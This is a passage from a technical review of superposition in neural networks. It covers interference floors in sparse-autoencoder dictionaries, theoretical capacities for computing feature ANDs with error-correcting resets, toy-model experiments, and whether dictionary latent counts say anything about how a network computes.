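(Σ pᵢᵢ)² ≤ d Σ pᵢⱼ²

The sum on the left runs over the diagonal and equals F, and the sum on the right runs over all entries. The squared entries therefore add up to at least F²/d. The diagonal accounts for F of this total, which leaves at least F²/d − F for the F(F − 1) entries that measure interference. Their mean square is at least

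(F²/d − F) / (F(F − 1)) = (F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For a width of 2,304, the formula gives:

| Features F | F/d | Minimum mean squared interference | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,608 | 2 | 0.000217 | 0.0147 |
| 18,432 | 8 | 0.000380 | 0.0195 |
| 184,320 | 80 | 0.000429 | 0.0207 |
| No limit | | 0.000434 | 0.0208 |

Going from 18,432 to 184,320 features raises the minimum squared interference by 13 per cent and its square root by 6 per cent. Once F is much larger than d, the minimum is close to 1/d and hardly depends on F. Even if a layer were exactly at the minimum and a researcher could measure its interference to within 1 per cent, they could not tell 230,400 features from a billion.

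### The geometry of released dictionaries

Borobia and colleagues compared 40 released decoder matrices with this floor, using the number of directions in each matrix as F. Twenty-four came from sparse autoencoders, and the other 16 contained the output directions of neurons in a model called LFM2.5. For each matrix, the team calculated the mean squared interference under the best possible linear readout and divided it by the floor. Random matrices of the same shapes had ratios of 1.0000 to 1.0005. All 40 released matrices had higher ratios, from 1.0055 to 1.2018.

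Random directions get near the floor without training, so being near it is not a sign of good training. The ratio depends on how evenly the directions share the available dimensions, which the team measures with leverage. A direction's leverage is the share of a dimension that it has to itself. It is 1 if the other directions can't rebuild it at all, and close to 0 if they can rebuild it easily. The leverages in a layer add up to d. If a direction has leverage h, its best linear readout has a total squared interference of 1/h − 1.

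Consider four latents in two dimensions:

| Arrangement | Leverages | Total squared interference | Ratio to floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents along each axis | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1.0 |
| Three along one axis, one along the other | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6 | 1.5 |

The first arrangement reaches the floor exactly, even though each latent has the same direction as another, so no decoder can distinguish the two. Borobia and colleagues use duplicated directions like these to warn that reaching the floor does not show that features are identifiable.

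The higher ratios seem to come from what the model learned, not just from fitting an autoencoder, though the evidence is from a single pair of models. EleutherAI, a research group, released dictionaries trained in the same way on ten layers of the small model SmolLM2-135M and on the same layers of a randomly initialised copy. The random copy's ratios were only 1.0038 to 1.0065, and the trained model's ratio was higher at every layer.

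The ratio also reveals little about dictionary size. In three dictionaries for one layer of Pythia 160M, each with 64 active latents, the results were:

| Dictionary size M | M/d | Ratio to floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5.3 | 1.0674 |
| 32,768 | 42.7 | 1.0749 |
| 65,536 | 85.3 | 1.0734 |

Making the dictionary 16 times as large raised the mean squared interference itself by about 22 per cent, almost entirely because the floor rose. The layer mattered more. In Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the last layer.

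Borobia and colleagues also used leverage to calculate how many latents can be active before at least one can no longer be read correctly in every combination, whatever linear readout and cutoff are used. The released matrices reached this point at 13 to 45 active latents, 4 to 40 fewer than random matrices of the same shape. But at the sparsity levels used in practice, nearly every latent in the random matrices fails the test too. This is a worst-case result, and the team did not check whether it affects ordinary use of the dictionaries.

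These measurements use only the decoder, so even dead latents change the leverage of the others. The results also describe the arrangement of a dictionary's directions, not of the model's features.

### When interference helps

Linear readouts can do much better when features are correlated. Suppose two features with equal variance and correlation r point the same way along one shared dimension, so that h = f₁ + f₂. The best linear readout then explains a fraction (1 + r)/2 of each feature's variance, which is half if the features are independent, as in the earlier example, and 95 per cent if r = 0.9. If the two features are always equal, the readout is perfect, although half of the reading of f₁ comes from f₂.

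According to a bound from Shi and colleagues, the best linear readout of F independent features of equal variance from d dimensions explains at most d/F of their variance on average. For 18,432 features in 2,304 dimensions, that is 12.5 per cent. A linear readout can explain more when the features are correlated, because most of their variation may lie in far fewer than F directions.

To test whether networks take advantage of this, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small ReLU autoencoder on about 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia. Its features were 10,000 common words, and each feature was on if its word appeared in the passage. The directions for the months formed a circle. No two were perpendicular, but a linear decoder still explained 98 per cent of the months' variance. When "December" appeared, it raised the network's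 estimate for "Christmas". When all the months appeared together, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled, which avoided a false positive.

One network used both helpful interference and a ReLU to reconstruct the word "Beatles". It could hardly reconstruct the word when no other words were present, but in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction. In similar passages that did not mention the Beatles, the ReLU and a negative offset suppressed the false signal.

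Prieto and colleagues also counted the words that overlapped with others but still passed a fairly lenient recovery test in a network with 800 dimensions. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. Allowing a nonlinear decoder therefore raises the count for the same layer almost ninefold, to 4,595.

Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features tend to get perpendicular directions in their toy models. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, related words instead formed clusters. This clustering was stronger in narrower layers and when training penalised large weights. Prieto and colleagues describe their setting as deliberately simple, and they don't have a full theory of when a network uses correlations and when it filters out interference.

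Overlap between directions is therefore an incomplete measure of interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose multiplying three quantities for each pair of latents: the overlap of their directions, the share of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their values on those inputs. Two latents that never fire together have zero interference by this measure, even if their directions overlap heavily. A positive result means the two contributions reinforce each other in the reconstruction, but this doesn't necessarily make the reconstruction more accurate.

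The ratios for released dictionaries, by contrast, weight every pair of latents equally, including pairs that never fire together. Some of the excess could come from correlated latents being placed close together, which might do little harm in practice. Borobia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A network that relies on correlations can make errors when the usual pattern breaks. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where a network can't use "December" to strengthen "Christmas". If a network has to read every such combination correctly with one linear map, the nearly quadratic bound still applies.

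## How many features a network can compute with, and what a reset does

A layer can store far more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once. A network also has to compute new features from the stored ones, which is harder. The usual test case is the logical AND. For example, the AND of a feature for French text and a feature for text about food is a new feature that is on only for French text about food. To simplify the mathematics, the theory assumes that every feature is either on (1) or off (0) and that at most k are on at once.

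### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

One neuron can compute the AND of two on/off features x and y as ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. But F features form F(F − 1)/2 pairs, so computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for pairs of features to share neurons. Each neuron adds up its own random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive only if at least two features in its subset are on. The average output of the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B estimates the AND of A and B.

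Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each neuron's subset includes each feature with a probability of 5 per cent. About 25 neurons include both A and B. If only A and B are on, all 25 output 1, so their average is 1. If A is on, B is off and a third feature C is on, about one in twenty of those neurons also includes C, so the average is about 0.05 instead of 0. Each further active feature adds 0.05.

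Smaller subsets would reduce this error, but with d neurons, some pairs no longer share any neurons once the probability falls to about 1/√d. The error in this construction is therefore at least about k/√d.

If the F input features are not in superposition, the number of neurons needed for this calculation grows only as a power of log F. If they are, about √F neurons are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable, so being able to read an AND from a layer doesn't show that the network uses it.

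A deep network can't carry all these ANDs forward. If 64 features are on, 2,016 of the ANDs are on too, and a layer with a few thousand dimensions can't represent that many active features at once. Each layer has to select which ANDs to pass on, and the capacities below are counts of these selected features.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

The next layer receives imperfect values, and an AND can make the errors larger. If x is on but has the value 1.1, and y is off but has the value 0.1, the neuron outputs ReLU(1.1 + 0.1 − 1) = 0.2 instead of 0. If both are on with the value 1.1, it outputs 1.2 instead of 1, so in both cases errors of 0.1 have grown to 0.2. Subtracting 1 would remove the error if both features were off, but when either is on, any positive error reaches the output. Two more layers of ANDs can raise the error to 0.8, which makes an off feature look much like one that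 is on.

A deep network therefore needs a reset, a nonlinear step that restores clean feature values before the next stage of computation. The two main constructions define "clean" differently. Hänni and colleagues require a linear readout of each feature to stay within a small error of 0 or 1. They show that a cutoff separating on from off isn't enough, because the next layer may be unable to compute an AND from values that can lie arbitrarily close to the cutoff.

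### Rounding the neurons

Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with correction layers. A correction layer works as follows:

1. It takes a linear readout of every feature, each with a small error.
2. It multiplies each readout by +1 or −1, chosen at random in advance, and adds it to each neuron in that feature's own random set of about √(d/k) neurons.
3. It rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. A staircase function made of eight ReLUs does this exactly for any total within 1/3 of one of these numbers.

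The first two steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can combine them, and the network never has to hold F separate values. If the errors are small enough, rounding removes them completely from the neurons, except where three or more active features share a neuron. But the features remain in superposition, so a linear readout of one still picks up interference of about √(k/d) from the others.

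The correction layer's tolerance depends on how many features write to each neuron, which is about F/√(dk). If each readout has an error of ε and the signs are random, the errors in one neuron add up to about ε√(F/√(dk)), which has to stay below 1/3. For a fixed k, ε can therefore be at most about d^(1/4)/F^(1/2).

With this correction, Hänni and colleagues prove that a network of width d can compute about d^(3/2) features per layer, apart from logarithmic factors. The network's depth can be any polynomial in F, and the result holds for all but a negligible share of inputs.

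The exponent describes very wide networks, but at ordinary widths the constants matter too. If the incoming errors are no larger than the interference between random directions, √(k/d), the error in a neuron's total has a variance of about F√k/d^(3/2). For three standard deviations to fit within 1/3, F must be below d^(3/2)/(81√k). With four active features and a width of 10,000, that limit is about 6,200 features, which is fewer than one per dimension. The construction would exceed one feature per dimension only above a width of about 26,000. Some rounding mistakes may be harmless, so a real network might do better than this estimate.

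### Thresholding back to exactly on or off

Adler and Shavit restore values to exactly 0 or 1. Their construction is simplest when each feature is an input to at most one AND:

1. Each feature has a code, a random set of neurons whose size is proportional to log F. When the feature is on, it adds 1 to each of them.
2. Averaging the neurons in a feature's code gives a readout of about 1 if the feature is on and a small value, of order 1/log F, if it is off.
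3. Each AND has its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. Both of its inputs add their readouts to every neuron in the channel. After the network subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, the channel has values near 1 only if both inputs are on.
4. The network averages each channel and writes the result in a fresh code for the next layer.
5. Two ReLU steps clean each neuron of the new code. They turn its value v into y = ReLU(v − ¼) and then into 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

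The last step turns any value of ¼ or less into exactly 0 and any value of ¾ or more into exactly 1. Since no error is left, any number of these stages can follow one another. The codes are random, but the designer can test the network on every pair of active inputs and draw new codes if it fails.

This method works for features that each feed up to about F^(1/4) ANDs. Features that feed more would create too much interference between channels. When both features in a pair exceed this limit, Adler and Shavit give each input a reusable code and read the AND where the two codes overlap, much as Hänni and colleagues do. Pairs in which only one feature exceeds it need a further division and an extra gate.

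The whole construction needs about √F log F neurons, so a layer of width d can compute at least about d²/log² d features. A counting argument gives the upper limit. With different parameters, the same architecture must be able to compute F ANDs in any order. There are F! orders, and specifying one takes about F log F bits. Specifying an order for 1,000 ANDs, for example, takes about 8,530 bits. A layer has d² weights, so if each weight has bounded precision, the layer can store a number of bits proportional to d². F can therefore be at most about d²/log d.

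This argument requires bounded precision, since a single weight with unlimited precision could hold any amount of information. Adler and Shavit obtain a weaker limit when the outputs can be in any order, and they warn that their result may overstate what is impossible in such cases.

| | Hänni and colleagues | Adler and Shavit |
|---|---|---|
| Values after a reset | Linear readouts within about √(k/d) of 0 or 1 | Exactly 0 or 1 in each neuron of the code |
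| Features per layer for a fixed k | About d^(3/2) | Between d²/log² d and d²/log d |
| Growth of the required width with k | k² | k2^k, with an extra log factor |

The last row limits what we can learn about language models from either theorem, because dozens of features may be active on a token. With k = 64, k² is 4,096 and 2^k is about 18 quintillion. In a layer a few thousand dimensions wide, neither theorem then guarantees any computation in superposition, though a network might still do it.

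### Why the two capacities don't conflict

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery in Computation in Superposition*, explain where the exponent 3/2 comes from. For a fixed k, Hänni and colleagues' computing layer produces an error of about d^(−1/2), and their correction layer accepts an error of up to about d^(1/4)/F^(1/2). The layers can alternate if

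d^(−1/2) ≤ d^(1/4)/F^(1/2)

Multiplying both sides by F^(1/2) d^(1/2) gives F^(1/2) ≤ d^(3/4), and squaring gives

F ≤ d^(3/2)

The calculation shows only where this proof stops working. A network might still be able to compute more features, and a better correction layer would change the result.

A better correction layer could not simply make the linear readouts more accurate, because when F is much larger than d, any linear readout has some interference between features of at least about d^(−1/2). Borobia and colleagues point out that Adler and Shavit avoid this limit by checking only which side of a cutoff a value falls on. Interference of 0.1 can be far above the limit and still cause no mistakes with a cutoff of ½.

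The practical gap between the two capacities is unclear. Borobia and colleagues put it at 30 to 60 times for widths of about 1,000 to 4,000, but their estimate ignores the logarithmic factors. With natural logarithms and all constants set to one, at a width of 2,304, d^(3/2) is about 110,600 features, d²/log² d is about 88,600 and d²/log d is about 686,000. Under these assumptions, the lower end of Adler and Shavit's range, d²/log² d, exceeds d^(3/2) only above a width of about 5,500.

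### When a cutoff recovers every feature

The condition for threshold recovery has a short proof, which Borobia and colleagues include. Suppose that all feature directions have length one and that no two overlap by more than μ in absolute value. At most k features are on, each with a value of 1, and other noise changes any readout by at most ν. A cutoff of ½ recovers every feature correctly if

kμ + ν < ½

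To see why, consider the readout along a feature's own direction. If the feature is on, it contributes 1, and at most k − 1 others interfere. The readout is therefore at least

1 − (k − 1)μ − ν, which is above ½

If the feature is off, at most k active features interfere, so the readout is at most

kμ + ν, which is below ½

For example, with three active features, overlaps of up to 0.1 and noise of up to 0.05, every active feature has a readout of at least 0.75 and every inactive feature has a readout of at most 0.35.

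This is a worst-case guarantee, so it allows few active features. With 18,432 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.12, and the condition holds for only four active features. Borobia and colleagues prove that when the active features are chosen at random, a cutoff works with high probability even for d² features, with up to about d/log d of them active, ignoring a constant factor.

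### A worked case with 64 active features

Take the same 18,432 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, with 64 features active. The interference in one readout has a standard deviation of √(k/d), which here is

√(64/2304) ≈ 0.17

A cutoff of 0.5 is three standard deviations above zero, so an off feature has about a 0.135 per cent chance of crossing it. With 18,368 off features, the network would wrongly read about 25 as on for each input. Because only 64 features are on, it would rarely miss one. In total it would read about 89 features as on, and more than a quarter of these would be wrong.

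Such a cutoff makes a poor reset because it turns each error into a full-strength feature, which then interferes with the others. Suppose the next layer stores all 89 features along new random directions and applies the same cutoff. The interference is now larger, so the number of features read as on, which had already risen from 64 to 89, rises to about 190. Repeating the step raises it to more than 900.

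A higher cutoff works much better because off features vastly outnumber on ones. At 0.65, each input has roughly one false alarm and one missed feature. The number of features read as on then stays nearly constant from layer to layer, although each layer still adds a couple of new errors.

### The open question of a robust reset

None of this proves that a network can reset d² features from any slightly damaged state. The cutoff theorem concerns reading features, but a deep network also has to write the result back into d dimensions in a form the next layer can use. Adler and Shavit do this for the noise their own codes create.

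Borobia and colleagues conjecture that a more general reset exists, one that would handle nearly d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors, with a module not much wider than d. For a fixed k, it would tolerate any readout errors up to about d^(1/2)/F^(1/2), which is d^(1/4) times the limit for Hänni and colleagues' correction layer. The next computing layer could use its output, which would give readouts of at least ¾ for on features and at most ¼ for off ones.

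At F = d², the proposed tolerance is about d^(−1/2), which matches the error from the computing layer. With a smaller improvement, where a reset tolerated errors d^(γ/2) times larger than Hänni and colleagues' layer does, the same matching argument would give a capacity of d^(3/2+γ). Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Proving that a reset works on error-free sums of feature directions would not be enough, because real inputs to a reset contain the previous layer's errors.

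### Few errors on average, or none on most inputs

A reset that makes no mistakes on most inputs may still have a high average number of errors. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how wide a layer must be to avoid mistakes on most inputs, and how wide it must be to keep the average number of errors low. They assign the features random directions, pick the k active ones at random, and compute the AND of every pair. Each AND has its own threshold unit, so the results concern the width of the stored vector, not the number of neurons.

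A unit adds the readouts of its two features. Without interference, the total is 0, 1 or 2, so a natural cutoff is 1.5. A higher cutoff is usually better, because far more pairs have one active feature than two. Li and colleagues found a sharp threshold for each combination of standard and cutoff. Below, a stands for √(2 ln k) and b for √(2 ln(F − k)).

| Standard | Cutoff | Required width | Limit when F is vastly larger than k | k = 64, F = 18,432 |
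|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors near zero | 1.5 | 8k(a² + b²) | 16k ln F | 14,300 |
| Average number of errors near zero | Best | 2k(√2a + √(a² + b²))² | 4k ln F | 11,200 |
| No errors on nearly every draw | 1.5 | 4k(a + b)² | 8k ln F | 13,700 |
| No errors on nearly every draw | Best | k(3a + b)² | 2k ln F | 11,000 |

The average number of errors is the stricter standard because errors come in bursts. Every AND that involves a given feature uses the same readout of that feature, so if an active feature's readout is unusually high, its ANDs with a vast number of off features can fail together. This is rare, but each occurrence adds so many errors that the average stays high.

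In a simulation with 1,024 active features out of 2^640, a width 1.5 times the threshold for error-free draws gave no errors in 4,096 draws, but the calculated average was about 2.8 × 10^19 errors per draw. In another simulation, with about a trillion features, replacing the cutoff of 1.5 with a better one raised the number of error-free draws from 2 to 3,984 out of 4,096.

The formulas in the table are accurate only for very large networks. With Li and colleagues' adjustment for finite sizes, the two widths for error-free draws in the last column fall to about 9,300 and 6,800. Recovering the 18,432 features without computing ANDs takes only about 2,300 dimensions with the best cutoff. That width is in the middle of the transition between failure and success, which fits the two errors per input in the worked case.

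Computing the ANDs directly therefore takes about three times the width needed to recover the features first and then apply exact ANDs, because interference in both features affects the total for an AND, while recovery deals with one feature at a time. This favors resetting features before combining them, although resetting them this way requires a threshold unit for every feature.

These results assume that the active features are chosen independently of the directions. If an adversary picks the active features, the width required for pairwise ANDs with a cutoff of 1.5 grows as k² ln F instead of k ln F.

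### Whether training finds these mechanisms

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their output channels in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a one-layer network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The network learned a dense circuit instead of the sparse kind in the proofs. Its inputs and outputs were not in superposition.

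Another toy model led to a dispute. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any time. One simple solution computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest, for an average loss of 0.083 per feature. The trained network had a lower loss, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a quirk of the design. The network gave each input a random direction, and these directions overlapped slightly. A connection that bypassed the neurons therefore mixed the inputs together. The neurons had to correct this mixing as well as compute the ReLUs, which amounts to training them on the target

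ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the mixing. Without M, the network did no better than the simple solution on sparse inputs. As M grew, the network's advantage also grew, up to a point. When the researchers took a network trained with M and continued training it without M, its loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution. This is strong evidence that the original result was not computation in superposition, although Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained network's weights.

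Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the bypass and trained the network on the fourth power of the error. This loss penalizes ignoring a feature more heavily, because one error of 1 adds as much to it as sixteen errors of ½, compared with four under the usual squared error. With squared error, the network still computed half the ReLUs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, and the solution that ignores half of them had a loss about 28 times as high. Every exponent above 2 that they tried gave a similar result.

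They also worked out how the network does it. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron is activated by 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights nearly invert this mapping from inputs to neurons. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies an input, they moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, using pairs of inputs that activate the same number of neurons. The strongest output was always the one for the input whose neurons received the values. A simplified network with the same sets of neurons and only three adjustable numbers came within 13 per cent of the trained network's loss.

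This code closely resembles the random sparse codes in Hänni and colleagues' proofs and is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. But the network had only two active inputs on average, and language models use neither of these losses when they learn to predict text. The network also shows no sign of a reset. A reset would restore the full values, but the network's outputs are smaller than the true values because shrinking them limits leakage into the outputs of inactive features.

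A related network comes closer to a reset. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that Gibson trained a one-layer network in 2026 to detect which inputs were active and to output the same fixed value for each active input, regardless of its strength. That network also learned binary codes. However, the task required it to discard the input's strength, so the result doesn't show that a network would develop a reset to protect later computation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether training a deeper network would produce error-correction layers.

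## Whether latent counts are evidence of a reset

Some published dictionaries have more latents than d^(3/2), roughly the number of features that Hänni and colleagues' construction can carry through a deep network of width d. If every latent were a feature, the network would seem to control errors better than that construction does. The strongest version of this argument has three steps:

1. Every live latent is a feature that the network computes with.
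2. There are more than d^(3/2) of them, so a scheme that keeps feature values only approximately readable would let errors build up over many layers.
3. The network works, so it must use a stronger reset, such as one that restores each feature to exactly on or off.

The converse argument starts from a dictionary with fewer than d^(3/2) latents and concludes that the network needs no reset.

Borobia and colleagues compared dictionary sizes with these capacity scales, but they call dictionary sizes "reconstructive quantities" and warn against reading them as measures of how much a network can compute. They don't name anyone who reads them that way. The LessWrong post on Claude 3 Sonnet made a similar comparison, between 34 million latents and the square of the model's width, but used it to estimate how many things a model can learn.

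### A ratio that the experimenter sets

Borobia and colleagues' paper on linear readout has two versions with different titles, *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery* and, later, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. The first version lists three dictionaries, each with eight latents per dimension and no dead latents:

| Model | Width d | Latents M | d^(3/2) | M/d^(3/2) | d²/ln d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
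| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 9,216 | 39,100 | 0.24 | 188,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 18,432 | 110,600 | 0.17 | 686,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 92,700 | 0.18 | 550,000 |

All three dictionaries are far below both scales. But because M = 8d, the ratio is

M/d^(3/2) = 8d/d^(3/2) = 8/√d

The ratio of latents to d^(3/2), where d is the model's width, depends only on d and on the researchers' choice of eight latents per dimension. Gemma 3 1B has the highest ratio because it is the narrowest of the three models. With 64 latents per dimension, the ratios would be 1.9, 1.3 and 1.4, so all three dictionaries would be larger than d^(3/2).

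The absence of dead latents doesn't make the ratio more informative. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained these dictionaries to study pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. They restarted dead latents every 2,000 training steps. They also kept 64 latents active on each token, so a latent in the smallest dictionary fires about 2,100 times on average in 300,000 tokens. Under these conditions, it's not surprising that all 9,216 stayed alive, and a larger dictionary might have had no dead latents either.

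The number of live latents is poor evidence about how a network computes, because it stayed the same when pruning destroyed a model's ability to predict text. Setting the smallest half of Gemma 3 1B's weights to zero raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64 to more than a million. New dictionaries trained on the damaged model still had 9,216 live latents, so the ratio was still 0.24. They left 29 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 37 per cent before pruning.

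### One network on both sides of the scale

The later version of the readout paper covers 40 released matrices, including three dictionaries for one layer of Pythia 160M. This layer has a width of 768, so d^(3/2) is about 21,300. Its smallest dictionary is below the scale and its largest is above it:

| Model | Width d | Dictionary size M | M/d^(3/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, smallest dictionary | 768 | 4,084 | 0.19 |
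| Pythia 160M, largest dictionary | 768 | 65,536 | 3.1 |
| SmolLM2-135M, trained | 576 | 36,864 | 2.7 |
| SmolLM2-135M, random weights | 576 | 36,864 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 0.25 |

Together, the two arguments would imply that whether Pythia needs a reset depends on which dictionary is used, though the network is the same. They would also imply that a model with random weights needs a reset, while Qwen3-8B, which is far larger and more capable, does not.

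Even if only live latents should count, their number would still depend on the dictionary size and the training method. The wide dictionaries may contain many dead latents, but more than two-thirds of the latents in Pythia's largest dictionary would have to be dead to bring its live count below d^(3/2).

Some dictionaries exceed even d²/ln d, the upper end of Adler and Shavit's range. McDougall and colleagues' widest dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B, which has a ratio of 0.24 in the first table, have about a million latents. That is about 27 times d^(3/2) and more than five times d²/ln d for this model. For Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary of a million latents would have about 1.5 times d²/ln d.

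A dictionary of 1,048,576 latents for a model of width 1,152 doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's theorem, even if every latent is a feature, because d²/ln d leaves out a constant factor. The theorem's limit comes from how much information a layer's weights can hold. Specifying an order for 1,048,576 ANDs takes about 19.5 million bits. A square matrix of width 1,152 has about 1.33 million weights, which can hold about 21 million bits at 16 bits each, so a million features can fit within the limit at that precision. The dictionaries also describe the residual stream, which collects the output of many layers, whereas the theorem limits what a single layer can compute.

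### From latents to features in use

The argument's first premise is that latents are features the network computes with. Splitting and composition can produce more latents than features, and the pruning study adds evidence that individual latents depend on the training run. Borobia and colleagues trained five dictionaries with different random seeds on the unpruned Gemma 3 1B. On average, only 2.7 per cent of latents had a match in another run. The test was strict because two latents matched only if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The dictionaries were trained on only 1.5 million distinct tokens, which may have lowered agreement.

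If every unmatched latent counted as a separate feature, the five runs together would contain about 43,600 features. This is more than d^(3/2) for Gemma 3 1B, while each dictionary alone has less than a quarter of d^(3/2) latents, so repeating the training would reverse the conclusion.

The same study also tested how much single latents affect the model's output by switching them off one at a time. For each model, the researchers tested the 100 latents whose directions best survived pruning and the 100 whose directions survived worst. In the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the average change in the output, measured as KL divergence, was 0.695 for the best survivors and 0.696 for the worst. The researchers concluded that surviving pruning doesn't make a latent more important.

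However, the procedure also replaced the model's activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, which left 37 per cent of the variance unexplained. That replacement could account for most of the change in both groups. If so, the test is weak evidence about whether the model uses any particular latent.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. Showing that a feature is in the activations supports only a claim near the bottom. To support a claim near the top, that the feature helps explain the network's computation, researchers must change the feature and measure the effect on behaviour. The reset argument requires this stronger evidence for tens of thousands of latents.

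Even a real feature may be stored without taking part in further computation. A layer can store far more features than it can compute, so a large dictionary could contain many stored features that later layers never combine.

### What the capacity scale assumes

The d^(3/2) scale assumes that the number of active features, k, is small and fixed. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, the required width grows as F^(2/3)k², ignoring constants and logarithms. Solving for F gives

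F = d^(3/2)/k³

The dictionaries in the first table have 64 active latents per token. Dividing by 64³, or 262,144, reduces the scale for Gemma 2 2B from 110,600 features to 0.4. This means only that the proof guarantees nothing at this sparsity, but it does show that comparing 18,432 latents with 110,600 features ignores the sparsity condition, which changes the comparison completely. Even with few active features, the omitted constants greatly lower the guaranteed number of features at ordinary widths.

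The theorems also treat every feature as either on or off, whereas latents take a range of values. Borobia and colleagues point out that if an active feature can be arbitrarily weak, no linear readout with a fixed cutoff can separate active from inactive in every case. With a cutoff of ½, for example, a feature value of 0.3 would become 0 and a value of 0.7 would become 1, so the network would lose information about the feature's strength. A network that uses these strengths would need a different kind of reset, and the d^(3/2) and d²/log d results don't give its capacity.

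Even where its assumptions hold, a network might exceed d^(3/2) by using correlations between features or by tolerating some errors. Borobia and colleagues describe d^(3/2) as a "template-specific certificate, not an impossibility result for other implementations".

Their experiments show that small networks with the same number of features and the same width can differ in how many active features they can handle. They trained networks to compute the ReLU of each of 400 inputs with 200 neurons, using either squared error or the fourth power of the error. They calculated how many features could be active before some combination made a linear readout with a cutoff fail for at least one feature. The fourth-power networks could handle eight active features, untrained random directions six, and the squared-error networks only one.

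The networks trained with squared error gave some features much shorter directions than others, so interference could easily hide those features. Counting directions would not reveal this difference, because every network had 400 directions in 200 dimensions. These networks have a single hidden layer and can't show how errors build up over many layers, but they do show that the number of directions doesn't determine how well features can be read.

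### One layer and a deep computation

Each dictionary in the first table describes a single middle layer (layer 12 in the Gemma models and layer 8 in Llama). A reset matters only if a network repeatedly computes new features from old ones, and one layer's dictionary doesn't show how many times this has happened.

A feature can remain in the residual stream for many layers without any layer recomputing it. Such a feature doesn't pass through the repeated ANDs that make errors grow in the theoretical models. The stream can also collect features from several layers that each compute fewer than d^(3/2), so finding more than d^(3/2) features at layer 12 would not imply that any one layer had computed that many.

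Dictionaries from several layers would help only if researchers could trace which features the network computes from which others. The pruning study was meant to cover three depths in Gemma 3 1B, but the runs at layer 18 failed because of numerical overflow. Even successful runs would have produced only a separate list of latents for each depth, without showing how latents at different depths are connected.

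### Why a small dictionary doesn't rule out a reset

The converse argument fails partly because a dictionary can have fewer latents than the network has features. The three dictionaries in the first table left 36 to 41 per cent of the variance unexplained, so they may have missed many features.

Hänni and colleagues' construction needs correction layers, which are a form of reset, even when the number of features is below d^(3/2). Being below that scale means that this kind of reset may be enough, so it would be a misreading of the theory to conclude that the network needs no reset.

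Interference also depends much less on the number of features than the argument suggests. The minimum interference in each linear readout is almost as high with eight features per dimension as with any larger number.

Borobia and colleagues suggest another reason why a dictionary might be smaller than d^(3/2). Citing Michaud and colleagues, they suggest that feature manifolds may use up capacity, so the effective dimension could be a better basis for comparison than the number of features. This caution is useful, but the sizes in the first table don't need this explanation because the researchers chose them.

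### What a count can contribute

Large dictionaries still provide some evidence about superposition. If a dictionary has more useful directions than the layer has dimensions, the directions must overlap, which makes it more plausible that the network's own features overlap too. Tests on individual latents, such as forcing Sonnet's addition latent to be active, show that at least some of these directions affect behaviour in the expected way.

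A weaker argument for resets relies on superposition and depth. If a network repeatedly combines overlapping features over many layers, interference could build up, so it is reasonable to ask how the network keeps errors under control. The number of features doesn't have to exceed d^(3/2), so the argument applies to a model with 8d features as well as to one with 80d.

In the first version of their paper, Borobia and colleagues accepted that dictionary measurements may suggest where to look for resets. Measurements other than dictionary size seem more promising for this. For example, the dictionaries for the trained and random versions of SmolLM2 are the same size, but the overlap between their latents differs.

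The later version keeps the warning about dictionary size and mentions the three 8d dictionaries only as background. Its main results are about how a dictionary's directions are arranged.

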